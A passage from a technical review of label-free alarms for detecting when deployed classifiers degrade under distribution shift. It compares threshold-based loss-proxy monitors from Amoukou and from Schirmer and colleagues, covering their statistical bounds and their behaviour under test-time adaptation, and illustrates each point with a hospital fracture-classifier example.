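For losses with more than two values, the loss threshold τ matters too. Raising it turns some high losses into low ones, so some correct flags become false flags and some misses disappear. Lowering it does the reverse, and can remove all false flags. With two classes, the Brier loss is u² for an X-ray that the classifier reads correctly and (1 − u)², which is at least 0.25, for one that it misreads. If the hospital sets τ = 0.04 and λ = 0.20, every flagged X-ray has a high loss whatever the diagnosis, so there are no false flags on any stream and the assumption holds for every possible shift, including the healed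 cracks.

But a high loss then no longer means an error. An alarm for high losses would go off for the healed cracks because the classifier's predictions for them have low confidence, although they are usually correct. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility argument, which was about error rates, because a low-confidence prediction has some Brier loss whichever diagnosis is correct. The bound on the expected loss is also useless here because it can never exceed τ, which is 0.04.

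### Searching a grid of quantile pairs

Amoukou and colleagues choose both thresholds together. Their procedure, with the grid from their worked example, is:

1. Train the error estimator on half of the calibration set, and compute the loss z and the proxy u for each example in the other half.
2. Take p from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and set τ to the p-quantile of the losses.
3. Take p̂ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and set λ to the p̂-quantile of the proxy values. This gives 90 pairs (τ, λ).
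4. For each pair, compute the false discovery proportion, which is the share of flagged examples with a low loss, and the power, which is the share of high-loss examples that are flagged.
5. Discard every pair whose false discovery proportion is 0.2 or more, and keep the remaining pair with the most power.

In the worked example, the best pair had a power of 0.72.

The limit of 0.2 is hard to meet for 0-1 loss. A well-calibrated two-class classifier is at least 50 percent confident in every prediction, so at least half of its flagged predictions are correct. The fracture classifier does better in the table only because it is overconfident on difficult X-rays. Even so, no pair in the grid qualifies. The grid's highest λ flags a tenth of the X-rays, and 37 percent of those flags are false.

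If the hospital extended the grid to λ = 0.40, that threshold would qualify with a power of 0.32. The bound for the portable machine would then be 11.9 percent, below the 15 percent limit, so the stricter of the two alarms would not fire. The more sensitive alarm would fire if sampling error were ignored, because the flagged rate rises from 3.9 to 12.6 percent. The calibration rule may partly explain why Schirmer and colleagues got such a loose bound from this method for 0-1 loss.

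The limit is easier to meet with a continuous loss, because lowering τ makes more of the flags correct. The lowest τ in the grid is the median loss, so at most about half of the source examples can count as high-loss.

### Maximising the F1 score

Schirmer and colleagues replace the limit and the power with a single score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of flagged examples with a high loss, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of misses. F1 is the harmonic mean of the power and the share of flags that are correct. For a fixed model the procedure is short:

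1. Compute the losses and proxy values of the deployed model on the calibration set.
2. Choose the τ and λ that maximise F1. With 0-1 loss, only λ matters.
3. Keep both thresholds throughout deployment.

If the model adapts, they keep τ and choose a new λ after every update.

In the table, F1 is highest at λ = 0.20. Lowering λ flags more X-rays, and this raises F1 only if the classifier misreads more than a fraction F1/2 of the added ones, about 32 percent here. It misreads 7 of the 20 X-rays between 0.28 and 0.20, so flagging them raises F1, but only 10 of the 70 between 0.20 and 0.10, so flagging those lowers it. Maximising F1 can therefore mean flagging a group of X-rays that the classifier mostly reads correctly, as long as it misreads more than F1/2 of them.

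For continuous losses, the joint search has a trivial solution. If τ is below the smallest loss in the calibration set and λ is below the smallest proxy value, every example has a high loss and every example is flagged. F1 then reaches its maximum of 1, but the flagged rate stays near 100 percent and the alarm can never fire. The algorithm as printed doesn't exclude this solution, because it requires only that τ lie above zero and below an upper limit. The alarm did detect a rise in Brier loss in the paper's experiments, so the search must have found a more useful pair. An operator should set a lower limit on τ, as the quantile grid does.

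### Matching the flagged rate to the error rate

Average thresholded confidence, the accuracy estimator of Garg and colleagues, uses an older rule that sets λ so that the flagged rate on the source data equals the error rate. Flagged errors count towards both rates, so the rates are equal when there are as many false flags as missed errors. In the table this happens at λ = 0.28, with 37 of each.

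With the portable machine, the method would estimate an error rate of 26.5 percent instead of 32, because misses have risen to 8.5 percent and false flags have fallen to 3 percent.

Garg and colleagues tried the highest class probability and the entropy of all the class probabilities as scores. After temperature scaling, estimates using entropy were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected and artistic versions of ImageNet. The errors were much larger when the new data contained kinds of objects missing from the training set. On one such benchmark, with 26 classes of non-living things, the estimates were off by an average of 18 points, though they were still better than those from the other methods tested.

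Their analysis of a simple model helps explain both results. The model has two classes, a reliable feature, and a spurious feature that usually agrees with the class. A classifier that relies partly on the spurious feature makes errors when that feature is misleading and the reliable one is weak. The threshold flags the errors closest to the decision boundary, along with an equal number of correct predictions on the other side. If misleading examples become more common, false flags and missed errors grow in proportion, so the estimate stays exact. But if examples with a strong reliable feature disappear, some false flags can disappear too, while the missed errors remain. The flagged rate then falls below the error rate, so the method overestimates accuracy.

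### Why no choice enforces the assumption

Garg and colleagues point out that the new distribution has its own threshold at which the flagged rate equals the error rate. Finding it would require labels from that distribution. The other two procedures have the same limitation because they use only the calibration set. The hospital would get the same thresholds whether its next patients had fresh or healed cracks.

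A limit on the false discovery proportion does not limit the number of false flags on the stream, because even if the proportion stays the same there, false flags increase with the total number of flags. F1 and the matching rule do not limit the number of false flags either.

The weaker assumption fails on ImageNet photographs with heavy noise. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to their F1 procedure, which never changes λ if the model stays the same. They leave better calibration for fixed models to future work.

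### How well the thresholds carried over

Amoukou and colleagues tested empirically whether good source thresholds remain good, using two regression data sets (California house prices and bike-sharing demand) and two classification data sets (HELOC, on home-equity credit, and NHANESI, a US health survey), all tabular. They used 60 percent of each data set for training random forests, 20 percent for testing and 20 percent for calibration.

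To create a shift, they removed part of the training data based on one feature. For a continuous feature, they removed 80 percent of the examples above or below its median. For a categorical feature, they removed one category. The resulting model did badly on the removed group, which they then gradually reintroduced in the test stream. They used a second random forest as the error estimator.

The error estimators were poor, with an R-squared (the share of the variation in losses that they explained) always below 0.3. The grid search still found thresholds with a false discovery proportion below 0.2 on the source data, and the power ranged from 0.4 for the worst estimators to 0.9 for the best. On the shifted streams, the power stayed in the same range and the false discovery proportion was almost always below 0.25.

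This supports the claim that a proxy can separate high losses from low ones without predicting their size. But the weakest estimators missed 60 percent of the high losses, which makes the bound loose. The shifts were also favourable, because bringing back examples selected by a feature changes how often each kind of input occurs but not how labels depend on inputs. The experiment did not include a change in that dependence, such as the new definition of a fracture.

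The grid search may account for part of the increase from below 0.2 to below 0.25. It selects pairs that have few false flags on the calibration examples, and some of those pairs have few only by chance. Their false discovery proportion would be higher on fresh source data, even without a shift.

### Using the same examples twice

The same luck affects the guarantee. The table shows which data each step uses, according to the two papers.

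| Step | Amoukou and colleagues | Schirmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Train the error estimator | Half of the calibration set | No estimator needed |
| Choose τ and λ | The other half | Whole calibration set |
| Estimate the source false-flag rate | Same examples as for the thresholds | Whole calibration set |
| Bound the source risk or high-loss rate | Same examples as for the thresholds | Whole calibration set |
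| Estimate the flagged rate in deployment | Unlabelled test stream | Unlabelled test stream |

Amoukou and colleagues appear to use the same labelled data for the threshold search and the bounds, since they describe no further split after training the estimator and use one symbol for the data in both steps. The algorithm of Schirmer and colleagues explicitly reuses the data in this way.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the estimated false-flag rate only if the thresholds were chosen without looking at the examples. Both procedures instead favour thresholds that produce few false flags on those examples, so the estimate tends to be too low. This raises the lower bound on the risk and makes false alarms more likely.

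The effect is probably small. If all 90 pairs had a true false-flag rate of 5 percent and their estimates were independent, the lowest estimate from 1,000 examples would typically be about 3.3 percent, which is 1.7 points too low. The pairs actually share most of their flags, so the bias is smaller, and Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points would cover even the full 1.7. The proof still has a gap, which the operator can close by splitting the labelled data or using a union bound.

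With a split, the hospital chooses the thresholds on one part of the calibration set and estimates the false-flag rate on the rest. Using 200 of its 1,000 examples for the choice increases the margin at level 0.025 from 0.043 to 0.048, and using half increases it to 0.061. But 200 X-rays contain only about 20 errors, so the choice of λ is rough. Schirmer and colleagues found that their alarm was only slightly slower with 100 calibration examples than with 1,000, which suggests that a rough choice is often good enough.

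With a union bound, the hospital keeps all the examples for both purposes and makes the margin wide enough for every pair in the grid to be covered at once. For K pairs it becomes

√( log(K/α) / (2N) )

For 90 pairs, 1,000 examples and α = 0.025, this is 0.064. Amoukou and colleagues use quantiles of the same calibration examples, but the hospital cannot, because the pairs must be fixed numbers. It could take the quantiles from other source data instead.

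In the fracture example, the union bound raises the flagged rate needed for an alarm from 28.6 to 30.7 percent, not counting the stream's own margin. The portable machine's rate of 30 percent would then never trigger the alarm. With the split into 200 and 800 examples, the required rate is 29.1 percent, because the hospital can still use all 1,000 examples to bound the source error rate, which doesn't depend on λ.

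For 0-1 loss, neither remedy is necessary. The hospital can assign each correctly read X-ray its proxy value and each misread one −1. The false-flag rate at any λ between 0 and 1 is then the probability that the assigned value exceeds λ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error of such probabilities at all thresholds at once, and its one-sided margin at these levels is the same as Hoeffding's. The margin of 0.043 therefore remains valid even if the hospital chooses λ using the same examples.

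The reuse is a problem only when τ is also chosen from the data. If the hospital chooses τ from ten values fixed in advance, the union bound has to cover only those ten, and the margin is 0.055.

### Choosing the tolerance and the false-alarm probability

The tolerance should be based on the decision the alarm is meant to support. If the hospital would stop using the fracture classifier at an error rate of 15 percent, because its radiologists do as well without it, the tolerance is 5 points. Amoukou and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, which suits an operator who wants to hear about any deterioration.

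More labelled source data can improve detection more than reducing the tolerance to zero, without making small, acceptable rises in the error rate grounds for an alarm. Suppose the monitor always flags seven errors in ten and false flags stay at 5 percent. With 1,000 calibration examples and a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate has to exceed about 34 percent before the alarm can fire. Reducing the tolerance to zero lowers that figure only to 27 percent, while keeping the tolerance at 5 points and using 16,000 examples lowers it to 25 percent.

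The false-alarm probability α applies to the whole deployment. With α = 0.2, the value in both papers, up to one in five deployments without a harmful shift could have a false alarm. That may be acceptable if the hospital responds to an alarm by having radiologists check a sample of flagged X-rays. If it responds by withdrawing and retraining the classifier, a smaller α makes sense.

Reducing α only modestly raises the flagged rate needed for an alarm, because the margins grow with the square root of log(1/α). In the fracture example, dividing all three error probabilities by ten lowers α from 0.2 to 0.02. After 10,000 X-rays, the flagged rate needed for an alarm rises from 30.5 to 33.1 percent.

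How the hospital divides α also affects how soon the alarm triggers. The fracture example has followed Schirmer and colleagues in assigning most of α to the test stream, but only the stream's margin shrinks as X-rays arrive. If the hospital instead assigns 0.02 to the flagged rate and 0.09 to each source quantity, the total stays at 0.2 and each source margin falls from 4.3 to 3.5 points. The portable machine then triggers the alarm after about 4,800 X-rays instead of 17,800.

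A very small α offers little extra protection against false alarms when the assumption about false flags is in doubt. If an operator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a benign shift will break the bound, most false alarms would come from the assumption failing, so lowering α from 0.02 to 0.001 would prevent few of them.

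## How the alarms perform on fixed models

An alarm with good thresholds can still fire late or never. Amoukou and colleagues measured how often this happens by running their alarms on labelled streams and withholding the labels from the monitor. The monitored model never changed. Their main results come from the more sensitive of their two alarms, which leaves missed high losses out of the comparison, with the tolerance set to zero. They compared it with the plug-in alarm, which averages the error estimator's predictions, and with a version of each alarm that uses labels.

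### Streams of photographs

The first test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Amoukou and colleagues trained a 50-layer image classifier on 60 percent of the photographs, and a second network of the same design to estimate the classifier's errors. The classifier does badly on men with blond hair. The error estimator had an R-squared of only 0.35 on the source data.

Up to step 4,990, the stream consisted of random test photographs. At each later step t, the next photograph showed a blond man with probability

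1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 4990)))

and was otherwise random. This probability passes 0.99 within five steps, so the shift is almost immediate and almost total. From then on, practically every photograph shows a blond man.

The alarm for the average loss fired quickly with labels, but its plug-in version, which doesn't use labels, fired only after a significant delay. For the threshold method, the lower bound computed without labels stayed much closer to the one computed with them, so the lack of labels delayed the alarm less. The paper shows these delays in a plot and gives no alarm times.

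A weak estimator can produce this difference even if it ranks the photographs well. Suppose the true error rate is 0.50 on blond men and 0.05 on everyone else, but the estimator predicts 0.20 and 0.08. When the blond men arrive, the average prediction rises by 0.12, while the error rate rises by 0.45. A proxy threshold of 0.15 would flag every blond man and nobody else, so the flagged rate would rise from near zero to near one.

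Amoukou and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They removed 90 percent of one class from the training data and gradually brought it back during deployment. The threshold method was again faster than the plug-in alarm and closer to its labelled version. These plots illustrate how the alarms behave, but they cover too few streams to estimate how often an alarm succeeds.

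### Artificial shifts and census data

Amoukou and colleagues reused the four tabular data sets from their threshold experiment. They again left a group of examples out of the training data and reintroduced it in the stream, repeating each split with 50 random seeds. This produced 7,273 streams, though many repeat the same shift.

The census data come from Folktables, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Amoukou and colleagues trained one random forest for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, then ran each model on the other 50 in every year from 2014 to 2018. That makes 250 streams per model, each with a shift at step 3,300. Because every stream moves to a different state, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time.

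The table gives the results at zero tolerance. Power here is the share of harmful shifts for which the alarm fires, and the false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that fire without a harmful shift.

| | Threshold method | Plug-in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts: power | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Artificial shifts: false discovery proportion | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Census data: power | 0.48 | 0.01 |
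| Census data: false discovery proportion | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Census data: mean detection time | step 3,727 | step 4,945 |

The threshold method had a lower false discovery proportion than the plug-in alarm on all four data sets. It also had at least as much power on three of them, at every level of estimator quality. On the fourth, the health survey NHANESI, the plug-in alarm had slightly more power.

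The drop in power from 0.83 to 0.48 may partly reflect the data used to fit the error estimator. In the artificial shifts, Amoukou and colleagues removed the group from the training data but apparently not from the calibration set, so the estimator could learn from labelled examples that the model fails on this group. In the fracture example, the hospital would need diagnosed X-rays from the portable machine before buying it. On the census data, the estimator was fitted only on data from the model's home state, which is closer to what most operators can expect.

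On the census data, the threshold method's alarms came an average of 427 steps after the shift, compared with 1,645 for the plug-in alarm. Each mean includes only the streams where that alarm fired, so the two means cover different sets of streams, and the plug-in alarm's mean is based on very few harmful shifts.

The threshold method's mean is probably also based on the larger shifts. By step 3,727, only 11 percent of the inputs have come from the new state, so the flagged rate in that state must be about 26 points higher than before to raise the running flagged rate by 3 points.

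### Two standards of harm

In the study of artificial shifts, the two methods answer to different standards. Amoukou and colleagues called a shift harmful for the plug-in alarm if the labelled alarm for the average loss fired. For the threshold method, they called it harmful if the labelled alarm for the frequency of high losses fired. The two standards gave very different counts:

| Data set | Streams | Harmful by average loss | Harmful by frequency of high losses |
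|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 62 | 10 | 48 |
| Bike sharing | 2,129 | 57 | 961 |
| HELOC | 3,385 | 774 | 1,283 |
| NHANESI | 1,697 | 377 | 679 |
| All | 7,273 | 1,218 | 2,971 |

On at least 904 of the bike-sharing streams, the shift is harmful when harm is measured by the frequency of high losses, but not when it is measured by the average loss. If both alarms fire on one of these streams, the result counts as a detection for the threshold method and a false alarm for the plug-in method.

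Fewer shifts also count as harmful by the plug-in alarm's standard. An alarm that fired at random would have a false discovery proportion of 83 percent by that standard, compared with 59 percent by the threshold method's. This difference could account for much of the gap between 0.11 and 0.41.

A rough calculation supports this. If the published rates apply to all the streams together, the threshold method raised about 300 false alarms on 4,302 benign streams (7 percent), and the plug-in alarm raised about 570 on 6,055 (9 percent). These figures are approximate because the published rates may be averages over the four data sets, but they suggest that the two alarms had similar false-alarm rates on benign streams.

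Using a labelled alarm as the standard also means that a correct alarm can be scored as false. With zero tolerance, any rise in the monitored quantity counts as harmful, but a labelled alarm detects a small rise only after many observations. If the label-free alarm fires on a stream with a small rise and the labelled one doesn't, the score counts a false alarm even though the model did get worse. The results therefore measure how well each alarm agrees with its labelled version.

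The standard for the threshold method may also be too strict on the model. In the CelebA plot, Amoukou and colleagues appear to compare the frequency of all high losses on the stream with a source bound that leaves out the misses. For the fracture classifier, this would compare 10 percent with 7 percent even when nothing has changed. Given enough data, the labelled alarm would then flag an unchanged stream as harmful. If they used the same comparison to count harmful shifts, some of the 2,971 shifts they counted were not harmful.

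The comparison on the census data is fairer because the same standard seems to apply to both alarms. A shift counts as harmful if the model's error on the new data exceeds its error on the calibration set. The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 is therefore better evidence for the threshold method than the gap between 0.83 and 0.67. But any measured rise in error counts as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small for most operators to care about. When Amoukou and colleagues raised the size a shift must reach to count as harmful, the threshold method stayed ahead at every level.

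### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Amoukou and colleagues refer to 0.41 and 0.11 as false-alarm rates, but their theorem does not bound these numbers. Three different quantities describe the monitor's false positives:

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery proportion among flagged inputs | Share of flagged inputs whose loss is low | Below 0.2 on the calibration set, by choice of thresholds |
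| False-alarm probability | Chance that the alarm ever fires in a deployment without a harmful shift | At most 0.2, if the assumption about false flags holds |
| False discovery proportion among alarms | Share of alarms that fire without a harmful shift | 0.11 on artificial shifts, 0.019 on census data |

A monitor can have many false flags without ever raising a false alarm, as long as the number of false flags stays at the level measured on the source data.

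The share of alarms that are false depends on how common harmful shifts are, unlike the false-alarm probability, which Podkopaev and Ramdas call the type I error.

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use a monitor with a power of 0.83 and a false-alarm probability of 7 percent. If 41 percent of them experience a harmful shift, the same share as in the artificial streams, about 11 percent of the alarms are false. If only 5 percent do, the same monitor raises about 42 correct alarms and 67 false ones, so about six in ten alarms are false.

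For the same reason, the 0.019 on the census data doesn't measure how often the alarm fires on a benign stream. The alarm fired on about 0.9 percent of benign streams if half of the shifts were harmful, and about 8 percent if nine in ten were, but the paper doesn't report how many were. Both percentages are well below 20 percent, but a low share of false alarms is easy to achieve when most shifts are harmful.

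The theorem also cannot fully explain these results, because its assumption failed, if only slightly, in about half of the streams.

### Results for the stricter alarm

In an appendix, Amoukou and colleagues report the results for the stricter alarm, whose guarantee covers all high losses. On the artificial shifts, it had a lower false discovery proportion but much less power, and it took much longer to fire. It detected no shifts in the California house prices, where the main study counted 48 of 62 shifts as harmful. On the census data, its false discovery proportion was 0.004 instead of 0.019, again with much less power.

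Part of this loss comes from the source miss rate, which is high with weak estimators. The stricter alarm in effect adds this rate to the tolerance. If 30 percent of source examples have a high loss and the monitor flags half of them, the flagged rate has to rise by more than 15 points to trigger the alarm, even with zero tolerance.

Schirmer and colleagues ran an independent test on a fixed classifier, using increasingly noisy ImageNet photographs. They compared every lower bound with an upper bound on the source risk, which includes misses, so this test is closer to the stricter alarm. Amoukou and colleagues' method had a very loose bound for 0-1 loss. It did much better for the Brier loss, detecting the harmful shift only slightly later than Schirmer and colleagues' own method, whose bound stayed close to the labelled bound for both losses.

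That result is encouraging for label-free monitoring of fixed models, but it comes from one network and one kind of noise. It also isn't a replication of the main results of Amoukou and colleagues, which concern a different alarm and mostly tabular data.

### When no alarm sounds

On the census data, the alarm proposed by Amoukou and colleagues missed 52 percent of the harmful shifts, although they claim in their abstract that it has high power under natural shifts over geography and time. An operator who gets no alarm therefore can't conclude that the model is still working well.

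Suppose the hospital thinks there is an even chance that patients from a new district have made its classifier worse. If the alarm has a power of 0.48 and almost never fires falsely, continued silence lowers that chance to

0.52 / (0.52 + 1) = 0.34

A one-in-three chance of a harmful shift when the alarm stays silent is hardly reassuring. With a power of 0.83, that chance would fall to about 15 percent. With the plug-in alarm's power of 0.01, it would remain at practically 50 percent, so silence would be almost uninformative.

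The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence early in a stream, because a small shift takes a long time to detect and the measured power counts every alarm up to the end of the stream. With the portable X-ray machine, for example, the stricter alarm can take about 17,800 X-rays to go off. The absence of an alarm in the first 10,000 would therefore be almost uninformative, even though the error rate has more than tripled.

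The 0.48 figure is also an average over moves between US states. It does not apply to shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, such as the new definition of a fracture, which can be detected only from new diagnoses.

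## Models that adapt during deployment

If a hospital's classifier does badly on X-rays from a portable machine, the hospital can use test-time adaptation to update the classifier on the new X-rays without diagnoses. The update often lowers the error rate, but it can raise it. It also changes the confidence values that a monitor uses to compute its loss proxy. Schirmer and colleagues designed their alarm for models that are updated in this way.

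### What entropy minimisation does to the proxy

A widely used adaptation method is TENT, introduced in *Tent* (2020). After each batch of inputs, it adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to lower the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ_c p(x)_c log p(x)_c

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1. The rationale for lowering it is that confident predictions tend to be correct.

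But the method also raises confidence in wrong predictions. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran TENT only on noisy ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified. Accuracy on other noisy photographs still rose by 10.5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent when TENT also used the correctly classified ones.

When Press and colleagues continued for up to 50,000 updates, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell. *Tent* had claimed that its objective, unlike other label-free ones, needs no limit on how far the updates go. In more than 98 percent of cases, the network's internal representations of the photographs formed tighter clusters both while accuracy rose and while it fell. During the decline, the clusters also drifted away from the representations of the training images.

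A shift can also cause trouble before the first update. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, finds that a shift can merge the clusters of different classes, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping. If the portable machine blurs the difference between hairline fractures and healthy bone, the fracture classifier could become increasingly certain of wrong readings.

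A monitor with a fixed proxy threshold would give misleading results after such changes. Suppose that adaptation doubles all the fracture classifier's logits. With two classes, this squares the odds, so a prediction with u = 0.20 (odds of 4 to 1) now has u = 0.06 (16 to 1). The classifier's predictions stay the same, and so does its error rate. But a fixed threshold of 0.20 now flags only X-rays whose proxy value used to exceed one third. The flagged rate on source data falls from 12 percent to less than 10, and the lower bound on the error rate also falls.

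Adaptation also changes the null hypothesis. With p_0 for the original model and p_k for the one that makes the predictions at step k, it becomes

(R_1(p_1) + R_2(p_2) + … + R_t(p_t)) / t ≤ R_0(p_0) + ε_tol for every t ≥ 1

Because p_k depends on earlier inputs, R_k(p_k) is the expected loss given those inputs. The confidence sequence allows this, but it should treat each batch as a single observation. The model updates on each batch before processing that batch's X-rays, so the flags within a batch are not independent.

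### Choosing a new threshold after every update

Before deployment, Schirmer and colleagues choose the original model's thresholds, τ and λ_0, and compute the upper bound U as they do for a fixed model. They then repeat these steps for every batch:

1. Update the model from p_{k−1} to p_k using the unlabelled batch.
2. Run p_k on the calibration set to get new losses and proxy values.
3. Choose the λ_k that maximises F1 on these values, keeping τ fixed.
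4. Compute the proxy values of p_k on the batch and flag those above λ_k.
5. Update the average flagged rate and the lower bound L_t.
6. If L_t > U + ε_tol, raise the alarm and stop adapting. Otherwise, release the predictions of p_k.

Keeping τ fixed keeps the definition of a high loss the same throughout deployment. When the logits double, step 3 lowers λ from 0.20 to about 0.06, and the monitor flags the same X-rays as before. Recalibration corrects any change in scale that preserves the ranking of inputs and affects calibration and test inputs alike.

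It cannot correct a change that affects only the stream. TENT lowers the entropy of predictions on the new X-rays, which may raise the model's confidence more on them than on the calibration set. λ_k is then too high for the stream, and the monitor misses more errors.

Forgetting causes the opposite problem. As the classifier adapts to the portable machine, it may become less accurate on X-rays from the old one. It then makes more errors on the calibration set, and maximising F1 tends to flag a larger share of inputs, even if the classifier is accurate on the new X-rays.

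### The original model's false flags

The monitor changes the model and the threshold at every step, but the lower bound always subtracts PFP_0, the false-flag rate of the original model p_0 with threshold λ_0. An adapted model can have a different false-flag rate even on source data. The table shows two ways this could happen to the fracture classifier when neither the X-rays nor its error rate has changed.

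| Per 100 source X-rays | Flagged errors | False flags | Misses | Error rate | Bound with original rate | Bound with model's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7 | 5 | 3 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Adapted, more false flags | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Adapted, fewer false flags | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10% | 2% | 5% |

In the second row, the monitor flags 16 X-rays and subtracts 5 for false flags, so the bound is 11 percent, which is higher than the true error rate. In the third row, it subtracts more false flags than there are, so the bound is 3 percentage points lower than necessary.

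The proof of the false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the assumption compares the false flags of p_k on the stream with those of p_0 on source data. But the assumption now has to cover changes in the model as well as the data, so it could fail at a hospital whose data has not shifted.

The monitor could instead subtract the average source false-flag rate of the models used so far. This would take no extra computation, because step 2 already provides the data, and the assumption would then compare each model with itself. But the margin would be larger, because the monitor would have to estimate a new rate after every update, with all the estimates valid at once, whereas the original rate needs only one estimate. If the k-th update gets a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/k², Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 calibration examples grows from 4.3 points to 9.5 by the 1,000th batch.

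### Four test streams

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm for 0-1 loss on four streams. They used a tolerance of 0.05, a total α of 0.2 and 1,000 calibration examples. They repeated each test 20 times, varying the calibration sample and the order of the stream.

| Stream | Task | Shift | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | None | No |
| ImageNet-C | The same | Gaussian noise at the highest of five levels | Within 25 batches |
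| Yearbook | Gender from school portraits | Trained on 1930–1969, tested on 1970–2013 | Yes |
| FMoW-Time | 62 kinds of land use from satellite images | Trained on 2002–2014, tested on 2015–2017 | No |

The results were the same for TENT and three other adaptation methods, SAR, SHOT and CoTTA. Like TENT, SAR minimises entropy, but it ignores the most uncertain inputs. SHOT adds training on the model's own predicted labels. CoTTA updates every parameter to match predictions averaged over altered copies of each image.

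With 32 photographs per batch, 25 batches contain at most 800 photographs. The alarm comes this quickly partly because the stream is noisy from its first batch. By the paper's formula, U is about 6 points above the measured source error, so the alarm line is about 11 points above that error. If 1,000 clean batches had come first and the noise had then raised the error rate by 40 points, the running error would have taken about 380 more batches to cross the line.

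The same 11 points matter for FMoW-Time, where the running error rose steadily but stayed below the line. Schirmer and colleagues count this shift as benign, but a rise of 8 points, for example, would also stay below the line and would be harmful at a tolerance of 5 points.

### Comparison with other bounds

When Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the noise on ImageNet photographs, TENT delayed the rise of the running error above the threshold but did not prevent it. The labelled alarm fired first, and the label-free one followed shortly after. They state that the label-free alarm can never fire before the labelled one if the assumption holds. This is true of the quantities the two bounds estimate, but each bound has its own sampling error, so the label-free alarm could occasionally fire first.

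On the four streams, the labelled bound detected every violation and raised no false alarms. The naive plug-in bound gave reasonable estimates, apart from its failures on Yearbook and its false alarm with CoTTA. The bound of Amoukou and colleagues raised the same false alarm. It also missed the strongest noise for three of the five models tested, and its stricter assumption failed in nearly every setting. CoTTA's averaging may reduce the model's confidence without adding errors, which would explain the false alarms.

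Amoukou and colleagues designed their method for fixed models, with an error estimator as the loss proxy, so this is a hard test for it. Schirmer and colleagues instead applied the method with the model's uncertainty as the proxy.

Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested the alarm of Schirmer and colleagues on a fixed network that classified small photographs with slowly increasing noise. The running error crossed its limit at step 600. A monitor with one labelled photograph per step raised an alarm at around step 800, but the label-free alarm, with 15 unlabelled photographs per step, did not fire during the experiment. This shows that lacking labels can impair detection much more than it did in the original experiments. Because the network did not adapt, the test did not measure how well recalibration works.

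### Whether the assumption held

Schirmer and colleagues used the test labels to check their assumption. For adapting models, it held at most steps. On FMoW-Time it failed slightly near the start, when the confidence sequence has its widest margin and can absorb a small violation. It failed for a whole stream only with the unadapted ImageNet model under the strongest noise. They attribute this failure to λ staying fixed.

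However, recalibration uses only source photographs, so it cannot adjust for the noise. For methods such as TENT, entropy minimisation could also explain the difference. It makes the model more confident on noisy photographs, which reduces false flags and adds misses. Both changes make the assumption easier to satisfy, so it may hold partly because the monitor has become less sensitive.

### Detecting a collapsed model

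Adaptation can make a model collapse, so that it predicts only one class, or a few, whatever the input. Schirmer and colleagues caused a collapse by running TENT with a learning rate of 0.1, which is far too high, on ImageNet photographs with the lowest level of noise. They set the tolerance to 0.2 so that the noise alone would not trigger an alarm. Within a few steps, the model assigned every photograph to one class, and the alarm fired shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the predictions stayed varied and the alarm did not fire.

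The labelled calibration set may explain why a confidence-based proxy can detect a collapsed model, even though such a model can be very confident. A model that always predicts the same one of 1,000 classes is wrong on about 999 of every 1,000 calibration photographs. F1 is then highest when the monitor flags nearly everything, so λ_k drops and the flagged rate on the stream rises towards 100 percent.

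ImageNet is a favourable case because almost all of these flags are correct. Suppose instead that the fracture classifier collapses and calls every X-ray normal, when 12 percent show a fracture. If its confidence no longer separates errors from correct readings, F1 is again highest when the monitor flags everything. The lower bound is then 100 − 5 = 95 percent, but the true error rate is 12 percent, within the hospital's limit of 15. The alarm is therefore false under the definition of a harmful shift, although the hospital would want to know about a classifier that never finds a fracture. Subtracting the adapted model's own false-flag rate of 88 percent would give a correct bound of 12 percent and no alarm.

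Checks based only on entropy can miss a collapse. SAR resets the model when its average entropy falls below 0.2. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that SAR's accuracy on images with an elastic distortion fell to 13.9 percent without triggering a reset. A detector that repeatedly re-classifies a stored, class-balanced set of examples triggered one reset and recovered seven points of accuracy.

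Counting the predicted classes is also unreliable. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that, without labels, a collapsed model looks the same as a working model on a stream that contains few classes. A calibration set avoids this ambiguity because its mix of classes is known. However, it reveals only failures that also affect source inputs, so it would miss a model that stays accurate on the old X-rays but gets worse on the new ones.

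### Other proxies

Schirmer and colleagues compared two loss proxies on ImageNet streams, one minus the highest class probability and the energy score. Both gave valid bounds, but the energy score gave looser ones for every adaptation method and shift they tried.

Uncertainty worked less well as a loss proxy for T3A and STAD, two last-layer methods that leave little variation in the class probabilities. The resulting bound was so loose that the alarm failed under severe noise. Distance to the nearest class prototype gave tighter bounds for both methods.

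Low variation would not matter if the ranking stayed the same, because the monitor chooses a new λ at every step. But with many classes, shrinking the logits can change the ranking, and no choice of λ restores the original order. For example, a model with 1,000 classes might give one photograph a logit of 10 for two classes and 0 for the rest, and a second photograph a logit of 9 for one class and 0 for the rest. The proxy values are 0.51 and 0.11, so the model is far more uncertain about the first. If all logits shrink by a factor of 100, the values become 0.99890 and 0.99891, and the model is slightly more uncertain about the second.

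### The price of recalibration

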